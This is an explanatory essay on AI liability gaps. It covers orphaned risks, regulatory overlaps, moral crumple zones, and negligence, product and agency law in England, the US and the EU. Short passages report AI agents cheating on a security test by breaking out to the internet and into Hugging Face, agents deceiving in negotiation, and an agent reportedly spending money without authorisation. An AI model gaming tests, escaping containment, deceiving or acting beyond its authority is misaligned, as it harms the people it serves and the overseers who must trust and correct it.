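# When AI harms fall between the categories that institutions use to assign responsibility

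## What does it mean for a harm to fall between categories?

Courts, regulators and insurers sort harms by what kind of thing caused them, such as a product or a service, a medical device or a doctor, a driver or a car, before deciding who should have prevented the harm or who owes money for it. These classes are *responsibility categories*, because they determine which institution handles the harm and who must answer for it. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be hard to place in one category because companies sell it like a product, people consult it like a professional, and it may also run machinery. A harm it causes falls between categories when it fits none of them, or when it fits several and the institution responsible for each expects another to act.

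In a hypothetical case, a patient with a new prescription for sleeping tablets asks a general-purpose chatbot whether it is safe to take one with an over-the-counter allergy medicine. The chatbot answers yes. Both drugs cause drowsiness, and that night the patient falls on the stairs and breaks a hip. When the patient complains, officials at the medical device regulator reply that they do not regard the chatbot as a device, because the company sells it as a general assistant and not for treating anyone. The board that licenses doctors and pharmacists disciplines only licence holders, and none took part in the conversation. The company's insurer replies that its policy covers data breaches and computer failures, not a broken hip. Each reply is defensible on its own, although the real rules on medical chatbots are more complicated and differ between countries. Together, the replies leave the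 patient with no option but to go to court, where the judge will also have to start by deciding how to classify the chatbot.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a milder version that has already happened. New York City offered a chatbot, MyCity, to people starting and running businesses. According to its answers, owners could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, and the journalists and watchdogs who investigated found it hard to say who was legally responsible.

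### Why institutions classify first

Institutions have good reasons to sort cases into categories before judging them. A legislature gives an agency power over only a defined class of things. The class also determines what counts as good conduct. A manufacturer has to get the design right before the first sale, while a doctor has to use judgement with each patient. Insurers need classes because they set prices before losses occur, which they can do only for losses that resemble one another. People who run businesses want to know their duties in advance, and they couldn't if every accident were judged from scratch.

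Sorting dangers into categories to assign responsibility is an old practice. Medieval English law, in Farrar's account, distinguished ordinary domestic dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, wild foxes and wolves. Owners were responsible for dangerous dogs, while people tolerated foxes and set out to kill wolves. The categories were meant to manage danger, not to rank animals morally, and they rested on two facts that anyone could check: how much damage the animal might do, and whether it had an owner. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by the same two facts.

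*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses a candle to illustrate the simpler way people assign responsibility for everyday machines. They hold the user responsible if the candle burns a house down in ordinary use, and the maker responsible if it explodes. This works because everyone knows what a candle is supposed to do, even without a manual. People have no such shared knowledge about chatbots. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about sleeping tablets, its maker can call that ordinary use, since the terms of service warn of mistakes, while its user can call it a malfunction.

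Two distinctions cause much of the trouble. The first is between digital and physical harms. Some institutions deal with data breaches, outages and software faults, others with injuries, fires and floods, and their staff, powers and budgets differ accordingly. Cyber-physical systems, such as water plants, infusion pumps and cars, use software to control physical processes, so they belong to both categories. The second distinction is between tools and professionals. Regulators examine the tools that makers supply, while boards examine the conduct of licensed professionals. The chatbot in the drug case resembles a tool because its maker supplies the same system to millions of people, but it also resembles a professional because it answered one patient's question about that patient's own medicines.

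### Agents, and the chain behind them

The chatbot only produced text. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, such as sending messages, making payments or changing settings, with little human approval. Both are usually built on general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. An agent adds action and persistence. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic systems as long-running ones that remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour over time.

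If the patient had used an agent instead of a chatbot, it might have read the prescription in the patient's email, ordered the allergy medicine from an online pharmacy and programmed the pill dispenser beside the bed. The patient would have fallen on the same stairs, but the case would also involve a purchase, a pharmacy and a piece of hardware, and the patient may never have decided anything. Weinstock told Farrar that an agent may split a person's task among thousands of specialised subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

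Any such system involves a chain of people. The *developer* builds the model or system. The *deployer* uses it for its own purposes, as a pharmacy might by offering the agent to customers under its own brand. A *third party* is someone who suffers harm without having a contract with either. The patient accepted terms of service and so is not a third party, but a cyclist whom the drowsy patient hits with a car the next morning is. The distinction matters because a contract can divide losses only among the people who agreed to it. Legal writers disagree about where in this chain liability is weakest. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the essential liability gaps for agents are mainly at the developer's end.

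### Four ways to lose an owner

An *orphaned risk* is a risk of harm that no identifiable party has a duty to prevent, investigate or pay for. It can arise in four ways, and a fix for one often doesn't work for another.

Sometimes officials are willing and have the power to act, but the conduct breaks no rule that they enforce. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of harms that the law does not yet fully recognise, including manipulation and certain violations of privacy. If a chatbot gradually talks someone out of a sensible decision, that person may suffer a real loss but have no claim that a court would hear.

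A harm can also fall between categories when a rule exists but no body has jurisdiction, the legal power to apply it to the party involved. The licensing board in the drug case may well have detailed standards for advice on combining medicines, but they bind only pharmacists. If a pharmacist had sent the patient the same sentence, the board could have opened a case.

In the third kind of orphaning, rules and jurisdiction are settled, but nobody can prove who caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that tracing the events behind a computer-related disaster usually leads in many directions, since such disasters seldom come from a single mistake. AI agents make causes harder to trace when they hand work to one another, and harder still when nobody keeps a record of what they did. In an ordinary lawsuit the injured person has to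 prove the case, so a missing record weakens the victim's claim and benefits whoever failed to keep it.

Finally, the liable party may be unable to pay, or may be out of reach. Commonly, the party is a small deployer with no insurance and an empty bank account. Leibo and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which an AI system earns enough to cover its own server costs and does damage years after its owner has died. They also describe agents assembled from open-source code by developers around the world, where tracing liability to any one contributor may be practically impossible. Maritime law long ago met the same difficulty with ships, whose owners might be foreign, distant or hidden behind shell companies. It let a court arrest the ship itself and, if no owner came forward to satisfy the claim, sell it to pay the judgment.

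Strictly speaking, somebody does have a duty to pay in that last situation. It still counts as orphaning here because nobody can carry out that duty, so the victim is no better off than if there were no duty at all.

A harm can be puzzling even when it is clear who is responsible for it. The Berkman Klein group regards MyCity as a low-risk system with a clear owner, and on that view whoever runs such a chatbot has to fix its mistakes and compensate anyone they hurt. The question of responsibility felt new because no official wrote the false answers, but the city was still just as easy to identify. Farrar recounts a similar incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face. The agents' behaviour surprised the people who made them, but there was never any doubt who those people were.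 Cases like these are a fair starting point for the argument that existing law is enough.

### Gaps and overlaps

When institutions fail to act on a harm, their inaction looks the same from outside whatever the reason. In a true gap, no institution could act even if its staff wanted to, whereas in an overlap, several could act but each waits for another.

The American legal scholar William Buzbee proposed a theory of this overlap in 2003, which he called the *regulatory commons*. He compared it to a shared pasture that every herder uses and none looks after. When a problem falls under many regulators and none has the lead, the first to act must commit staff time, face lawsuits and quarrel with industry, while the benefit is spread widely. If none of them acts, the blame is spread widely too. Citizens who want action do not know which regulator to press. A sensible agency head will then spend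 a limited budget on problems that are clearly the agency's own, and the shared problem goes unattended even though existing law gives regulators more than enough power to deal with it.

Distinguishing a gap from a commons matters because they need different remedies. Giving an agency a new power closes a gap. In a commons, where institutions' powers already overlap, the same reform may only add another body that can wait for the others to act, so it is better to name one lead body and require it to act. A rough test is to imagine each institution trying to act. The problem is a gap if a court would strike down the attempt and an overlap if it would uphold it. In the drug case, the licensing board probably faces a gap because it has no licence holder to discipline. The device regulator is harder to classify. Its officials accepted the company's description of the chatbot, but if they were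 free to consider how people actually use it, they had a power they did not use.

### Three older ideas

Philosophers and social scientists were writing about missing responsibility for machines well before chatbots. Three of their ideas are easily confused with a classification gap, but each describes a different failure.

Matthias's argument for a *responsibility gap* starts from the premise that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives. With ordinary machines, control passes from maker to operator through the manual. The maker specifies what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for that behaviour by switching it on. This transfer fails when a machine learns while it operates, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that neither of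 them supplied. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tall building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The maker could not have foreseen that particular delay, and the operator did not choose it. Better engineering cannot remove such errors, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Creators have even less control over autonomous agents, which act where their creators cannot watch them and whose faults may be reported only much later. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to justly take responsibility for them.

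Matthias's argument is weaker than its fame suggests. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be held responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. This is a large concession, because anyone who releases a machine knowing it will make unpredictable errors has control over the decision to release it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a later reply, argues that autonomous systems need not produce a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, whereas the law can make a party pay without finding that anyone deserved blame.

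The responsibility gap is different from a gap in classification. Everyone knows what a lift is. It has a maker, an operator and an inspector, but if Matthias is right, it lacks a person who deserves the blame. The drug case may be the reverse. Suppose the company knew that thousands of people a day asked about drug combinations, found in testing that some of the answers were dangerous, and released the chatbot anyway. The company would clearly have had control and been at fault, but the regulator and the board could still send the same replies.

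The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name *problem of many hands* to cases in large organisations where responsibility is spread over so many people that no single person seems accountable for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s, and warned in a 1996 paper that computers were eroding accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the argument. A person deserves blame when they cause harm and their action was faulty. When many people contribute to one system, it is harder to tell who caused a harm, and each contributor can sincerely doubt that they did. Nissenbaum listed three further barriers to accountability. Developers treat "bugs" as inevitable, which hides the fault. People blame the computer, which hides the people who could answer for the harm. Software companies keep ownership of their programs while disclaiming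 liability for them in the terms of service.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies these barriers to a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The case shows how the problem of many hands differs from a missing category. The Therac-25 was a medical device, so it fell under the US Food and Drug Administration, which changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after the accidents. The difficulty was working out who, among the people who had designed, programmed, sold and run the machine, had done what. A classification gap can arise even when only one person is involved. A programmer who builds and runs a drug-advice chatbot alone may fall outside the remit of every regulator in the country. The two problems overlap on proof, because the involvement of many people is a common reason why nobody can show who caused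 a harm.

The third idea concerns misplaced blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its central image from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling loop. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but then a relief valve opened and jammed, letting cooling water drain out. Backup pipes could not help because a worker had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed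 that they were closed. According to Elish, the control room also had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. Believing there was too much water, they turned off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Journalists quickly attributed the accident to human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident. The operators did make the last mistakes, but other people had designed the control room without a gauge the operators needed, and managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish argues that a story about the person at the controls leaves out these designers and managers.

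In a crumple zone, unlike an orphaned risk, somebody is held responsible for the harm, perhaps in court. This is worse in one respect, because the risk looks as if someone has already dealt with it, whereas a risk with no owner may embarrass a legislature into acting. Categories can themselves create crumple zones. A rule that makes "the driver" or "the supervising clinician" responsible for whatever an automated system does will always hold someone responsible, however little that person could see or change. An August 2026 essay on AIhub adds that such people also correct an AI system before it fails, and that others then credit the system with the reliability. If that is right, an organisation that removes these people to save money will lose a layer of prevention it never knew it had.

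### The test

All this suggests asking four plain questions about any harm, whatever category it seems to belong to:

1. Who had to prevent it?
2. Who must investigate it?
3. Who must pay for it?
4. Can they?

The questions are separate because they often have different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, which concerns who has to compensate, and so overlook the duties that come with a role. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had earlier distinguished several senses of "responsibility". A ship's captain is responsible for the passengers because of the job, a storm can be responsible for a wreck in the sense of causing it, a shipping company can be responsible in that it must pay, and a person can be responsible in that they have the mental capacities that blame requires. The first three questions match the first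 three senses fairly closely, since investigation establishes causes. The fourth extends Hart's last sense from mental capacity to practical means: information, authority, money and access to the evidence.

The political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability offers a rival checklist, which Cooper and colleagues turn into four parameters: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. It suits the study of public bodies, where the main aim is to have an official explain a decision and face the consequences. It is less useful to a person with a broken hip, because an official may explain a failure fully to the right audience without having had any duty to prevent it or any means of paying for it.

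At Three Mile Island the fourth question matters most, because the operators had to prevent a meltdown and were poorly placed to do it without the gauge. In the drug case, no regulator had to check the chatbot's answers before patients relied on them, and none now has to find out how many other patients got the same answer. Nobody is therefore responsible for prevention or investigation unless the company volunteers. The company can be identified and may be very rich, but whether it has to pay the patient depends on whether a court treats the answer as a defective product, as careless conduct, or as neither.

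## How does civil liability law classify harm done by an AI agent?

Civil liability law governs when one person must compensate another for a loss. Regulators often have to classify a thing before they can act on it, but a person who sues can bring claims under several legal categories based on the same facts, and only one claim needs to succeed. Most of these categories belong to tort law, which covers wrongs between people who may have no contract with each other.

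An invented accident shows how the routes differ. A firm of surveyors manages a block of flats and uses an AI agent to sort repair requests and book contractors. A software company built the agent on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. A tenant reports that the boiler flame has turned yellow. The agent mistakes this for a duplicate of a report it has already closed and, without being told to, cancels the gas engineer's visit. That night carbon monoxide leaks into a flat, and a guest is taken to hospital. The fire service closes the street, and the café next door loses a week's trade, though it suffers no physical damage. Contracts will settle much of how the firm and its suppliers divide the losses, but the guest and the café are not parties to those contracts.

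### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The guest has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury was foreseeable.

The surveyors would struggle to deny a duty to people sleeping above a boiler they manage. The duty is less certain further up the supply chain. The most detailed guidance for England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on harm that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of judges, lawyers and academics backed by the Ministry of Justice, published it in July 2026. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely,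 harmful and hard for users to spot. The company behind the repairs agent could well meet that test, since a surveyor who never sees a cancelled booking cannot correct it. The developer of the underlying model probably owes no duty for uses that it could not foresee, because customers can use a general-purpose model in so many ways. This supports Rossini's view that the main gaps lie at the developer's end. It also leaves the application company in what A&O Shearman's lawyers call the "squeezed middle", facing claims that it may be unable to pass on to its own supplier.

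A court decides whether a defendant broke its duty by comparing the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same position. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the issue for a deployer is whether it could reasonably rely on this agent for this job, given how closely it supervised the results. He borrows a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is due if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose that checking a cancelled gas visit takes £2 of staff time, and that one unchecked cancellation in 10,000 leads to an injury costing £500,000. The expected harm is £50 per cancellation, so a firm that skips the check is careless. The firm would not have to check cancelled visits to change light bulbs, because the expected harm would be less than £2.

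A victim can also lose under this formula. If the surveyors chose a suitable agent, tested it and checked its gas cancellations, they did what the law required, even if a competent employee missed one bad decision. Herbosch stresses that an error alone does not prove that a developer was careless either. Every AI system makes some mistakes, and reducing one kind can increase another. For example, an agent tuned never to miss a dangerous boiler will send engineers on many unnecessary visits.

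Herbosch argues that negligence law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable. Foreseeability has attracted the most worry because nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do, but anyone can foresee that an agent with the power to cancel gas visits will sometimes cancel the wrong one, and that somebody may breathe the fumes. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, likewise argues that developers should not escape liability because the particular chain of events was novel or obscure.

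Published tests make it harder for a company that deploys an AI agent to claim it could not have foreseen the agent's workarounds. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a Stanford white paper, describes 50 trials in which AI agents faced a series of problems. The agents never drifted from their goal, and under severe constraints some switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code, though their instructions suggested neither. In a separate negotiation experiment, agents used deception to get better terms.

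Herbosch limits his reassurance to systems built for specific tasks. He concedes that if agents can do many unrelated things, even the kind of harm may become unpredictable. Many agents have already become more general. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent from early 2026 that could read email, manage calendars, deploy code and run commands on its owner's computer. Because its tasks were so varied, it is hard to say what kind of accident its owner should have expected.

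The guest must also show that the injury would not have happened *but for* the defendant's carelessness. This means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the company had been careful, and a more careful company's agent might have cancelled the visit too. The UKJT suggests that experts could rerun a system with different inputs or safeguards. Suppose that the agent wrongly cancels the visit in 90 of 100 reruns, but in only 30 of 100 with a safeguard that the company carelessly left out. If the safeguard never causes a cancellation itself, it would have prevented 60 of the 90 errors, or about 67%, and the guest wins on the balance of probabilities. If the agent still cancels in 60 reruns with the safeguard, it would have prevented only a third of the errors. The guest then loses under the ordinary test, even though the company's carelessness made the accident 50% more likely.

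English courts can sometimes avoid such results by drawing inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records created the uncertainty. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final statement also refers to a doctrine for cases in which several parties each broke a duty and contributed to one injury, though no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. In those cases, it is enough that a party "materially contributed to the damage". In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords went further by accepting proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk, because science could not show whose asbestos had made the claimants ill. No court has yet extended *Fairchild* beyond personal injury, so it might help the guest but not the café. A comparable American doctrine compensates people for a lost chance of a better outcome. Courts use it mainly in medical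 malpractice cases, and Herbosch expects victims outside medicine to struggle unless judges extend it.

### Vicarious liability and agency law

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a human clerk had carelessly cancelled the engineer, the guest would have had to prove only the clerk's carelessness, and the surveyors would have had to pay even if they had trained and supervised the clerk well.

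The UKJT reasons that a party cannot be vicariously liable for an AI agent, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in their own right, and an AI system is not a legal person. The surveyors remain vicariously liable for an employee who misuses the agent, but not for the agent's own mistake, so the guest has to show that the firm itself was careless. Replacing a clerk with software has therefore reduced the firm's exposure to liability, even though the work and the mistake are the same.

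Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. They want courts to judge the agent's conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and to hold whoever used it responsible for the result. English law reaches a similar outcome only in some situations. Some duties are *non-delegable*, meaning that the party who owes them stays liable even if another person or a machine does the work. A hospital owes such a duty to its patients, and an employer owes one to its staff. In the UKJT's example, a hospital trust could be liable for a faulty AI diagnostic tool even after taking every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. The guest is neither a patient nor an employee, and would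 need some other rule, perhaps in landlords' gas-safety duties, to get the same protection.

Agency law fits AI better when the dispute is about a contract. It determines when one party's acts bind another, called the *principal*. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. If the repairs agent had ordered 40 new boilers, the surveyors could not have avoided the contract just by saying that nobody had read the order. Gervais and Nay want to extend this approach so that courts attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people behind it without treating the agent as a person.

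It may be unclear who those people are. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law cannot adequately deal with "shadow principals", the parties behind an AI agent other than the person it appears to serve. For instance, the surveyors give the repairs agent its tasks, but two other companies trained and configured it. Lee would adapt agency law to this situation rather than abandon it.

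Two North American cases are often cited as proof that courts can already handle such harm, but neither made a company automatically liable for its AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024. It found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Other courts need not follow the decision, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

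In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company whose software had screened his applications to many employers, alleging discrimination. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could count as the employers' agent under US anti-discrimination law, since they had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. The "agent" here is the company, a legal person, not its software. The ruling gives people harmed by an AI tool a way to sue a supplier they have no contract with, but it depends on the wording of discrimination statutes. Neither order decided whether the software had discriminated.

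### Product liability

Product liability holds a maker responsible for harm caused by a defective product. It is often strict, so the guest could win without proving that anyone was careless. But it applies only if the agent counts as a product, and courts have long tended to treat software as information or a service.

In Britain, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it forms part of a physical product, according to the UKJT. The guest could claim under the Act if the repairs agent came built into a boiler controller, but probably cannot because the surveyors rent it over the internet. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, said in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats pure software.

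American courts are deciding this question case by case. Gervais and Nay contrast two decisions. One court treated a risk-assessment tool for judges as information, not a product. In the other case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot sold to consumers, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its missing safeguards, as distinct from the ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction would help the guest, who complains that the company designed an agent able to cancel gas visits without asking anyone. But the ruling decided only that the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the design was defective.

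Even where software is a product, liability may not be strict in practice. US law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. Only manufacturing defects bring truly strict liability. Bad decisions by an AI system normally count as a design problem, so the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. Herbosch proposes treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring more cases under strict liability. He also suggests that, where people could do the job instead, courts should include a design without AI among the alternatives they consider.

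### Professional liability

The surveyors are professionals, so English courts would measure them against competent members of their profession. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the UKJT statement, lists ways a professional could fall short, including choosing an unsuitable model, failing to investigate it properly, and failing to test its output. A professional could also be liable for not using AI where a competent colleague would have. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has published guidance on using AI, and Mishcon de Reya expects such documents to shape how courts assess liability. The guest's lawyers could therefore hold the firm to a written standard, which most victims of AI agents lack.

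The standard applies to the professional, however, and not to the software. If the building's owner dismissed the surveyors and bought the agent directly, nobody in the chain would belong to the profession. Herbosch notes that courts have historically hesitated to hold programmers to a professional's standard of care. This route therefore works best while AI assists professionals, and becomes weaker as it replaces them. (Medical malpractice has its own version of the problem.)

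It can also put too much responsibility on the professional. The UKJT considers failure to oversee an AI system's output likely to be negligent, but Herbosch points out that people are bad at watching a routine process for rare failures, and that frequent warnings teach them to ignore warnings. He would relax the standard slightly for people supervising repetitive work. Without some allowance like this, the surveyor on duty could end up in Elish's "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system too fast or too dull to watch.

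### The case that existing law is enough

The UKJT concludes that English law needs no special regime for AI, though it accepts that people are uncertain about whether victims have a claim and against whom. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce distinguishes true legal novelty, which it considers rare, from new facts to which judges can apply old principles. The common law adapted to earlier technologies by analogy, and the taskforce sees no reason why AI should be harder. Its opinion carries weight because of who is involved, but it does not bind judges, and few AI cases have reached the English courts.

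Gervais and Nay make a different argument for the same position. They argue that courts have always inferred intent from conduct, without needing to look inside a mind, and that courts attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. They separate three questions that people often confuse: whether an AI system is a legal person, whose conduct its actions count as, and how society pays for the damage. A court can decide whose conduct the actions count as without deciding whether the system is a legal person. If the court treated an agent's behaviour as legally meaningless, the surveyors, the software company and the model developer could each blame the machine's autonomy, an excuse they lose when the court attributes the behaviour to them.

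Ayres and Balkin start from rules that require a state of mind, such as the American rule that public figures suing for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone knows nothing, so a literal reading of the rule could make everybody immune. The authors reply that such rules exist to protect human freedom, which software does not have, and that courts should therefore ask whether the people who designed and used the system took reasonable care. (Criminal intent is harder to replace in this way.)

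Herbosch blames much of the alarm on *technological exceptionalism*, the assumption that a new technology requires new law. He finds that AI agents resemble ordinary products in most respects from an economic point of view, and that the difficulties they raise, such as complexity and uncertain causes, have precedents elsewhere.

These arguments make a good case that the basic concepts of tort law still apply to AI. They don't show that victims will be compensated, and most of these writers don't claim that they do. Ayres and Balkin describe what courts should do. Gervais and Nay accept that fault-based liability will often be insufficient where systems are opaque, adaptive and widely deployed, and they suggest compulsory insurance or compensation funds. Herbosch finds that current US law often leaves the cost with the victim or the deployer, and would prefer strict liability for developers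 in many cases.

The UKJT's position on highly autonomous systems is less settled than its conclusion suggests. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons take the statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Lawyers at A&O Shearman report that the UKJT acknowledges courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. These readings are compatible because, as users do less, the developer becomes the natural defendant, but it also becomes harder to identify anything the developer did carelessly.

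### Which objections survive?

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that the frameworks for assigning responsibility are breaking down as AI systems begin to plan and act on their own. This claim is too broad if applied to all of negligence law, but parts of it are sound.

The objection that agents behave unforeseeably is weak in its usual form, since a victim has to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. It is much stronger when the defendant took reasonable care and the agent caused harm anyway. Tort law leaves many blameless accidents uncompensated, but the comparison with the clerk suggests that this case is different. Every task that moves from employees to agents takes some protection away from third parties, though no legislature decided that it should. Of all the objections, this one points most clearly to a gap that AI itself creates.

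Tracing causes is difficult, but the difficulty is often avoidable. If records are missing, a court can assume they would have hurt the case of whoever should have kept them, and Herbosch argues that keeping logs should count as part of reasonable care. The difficulty remains when the records are complete but don't explain the decision, or when several companies' agents contributed to it. Judges could then extend existing doctrines to help the victim, but they don't have to, so a victim deciding whether to pay for a lawsuit can't count on it.

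The café is in the worst position because its loss is *purely financial*, meaning that it does not follow from any injury to its owner or damage to its property. Neither English nor American law recognises a general duty to protect strangers from such losses, partly because a single mistake could otherwise lead to an indefinite number of claims. The café's suppliers also lost orders when the street closed, for example, and local taxi drivers lost fares. AI did not create this gap, since a human clerk's mistake would have left the café just as badly off. But AI may widen the gap a great deal, because agents mostly handle bookings, payments and messages, where mistakes lose money and seldom cause physical injury. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions an early example in which OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly spent someone's money without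 authorisation, though that person, unlike the café, had a contract with the agent's developer.

A last objection is that a court may be unable to find anyone behind an agent. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that corporations, Hindu idols and even rivers with legal personality have always acted through human officeholders, who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that role. Attributing an agent's conduct to its principal does not help the victim if the principal is unknown. Rajagopalan argues that making the agent a legal person would not help either, because the problem is enforcement.

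### What legislatures have changed

In California, defendants may not argue that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. This rule, set by Assembly Bill 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. *Developer Liability for Autonomous Agent Actions* (Vaughan, 2026) discusses the law alongside the July break-in at Hugging Face. After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive demanded accountability from AI developers whose models go rogue. If the company sued in California, OpenAI could not argue in its defence that its models had acted on their own.

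Under California's law, the surveyors could no longer argue that "the agent did it", but they could still argue that they were careful and that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which was always the better defence. Defendants may also contest causation or argue that somebody else was at fault. The law creates no new duty of care and does not make anyone vicariously liable for software. Singapore is at an earlier stage, with a discussion paper on responsibility for AI agents that appeared in May 2026 and has not changed the law.

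The European Union has gone much further: its new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly makes software a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may leave people harmed by some agents run at home without a maker to sue.

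Under these rules, the software company would be liable to the guest if its agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, even if the company had been careful. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety. The maker of a defective component is liable too, so the guest could sue the developer of the underlying model, even though a negligence claim against that developer would probably fail in England.

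The directive also makes a case easier to prove, in steps:

1. The guest presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
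3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if injuries of that kind typically result from such a defect.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the guest need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the company's control, although member states may restrict that defence. Developers of agents will surely try this defence, but it is demanding because it depends on what anybody could have discovered, not on what the company noticed.

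The directive compensates people for death, for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. It excludes purely financial loss, discrimination, breaches of privacy and damage to property used only for business. Companies cannot claim under it. The café would receive no compensation under the directive, and neither would a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejected. A deployer such as the surveyors is usually not liable under the directive unless it substantially modified the agent. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a court would have to decide whether the drug-advice chatbot's false answer about sleeping tablets is a defect in the software or merely wrong information.

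The European Commission had planned a second law to work alongside the first and cover much of this gap. It proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

| | New Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | A defective product, without proof of fault | Fault, under each country's own law |
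| Who could sue | People only | People and companies |
| Main defendants | Manufacturers, component makers and importers | Anyone at fault, including deployers |
| Losses | Injury, private property and private data | Any loss that national law compensates, including financial loss and discrimination |
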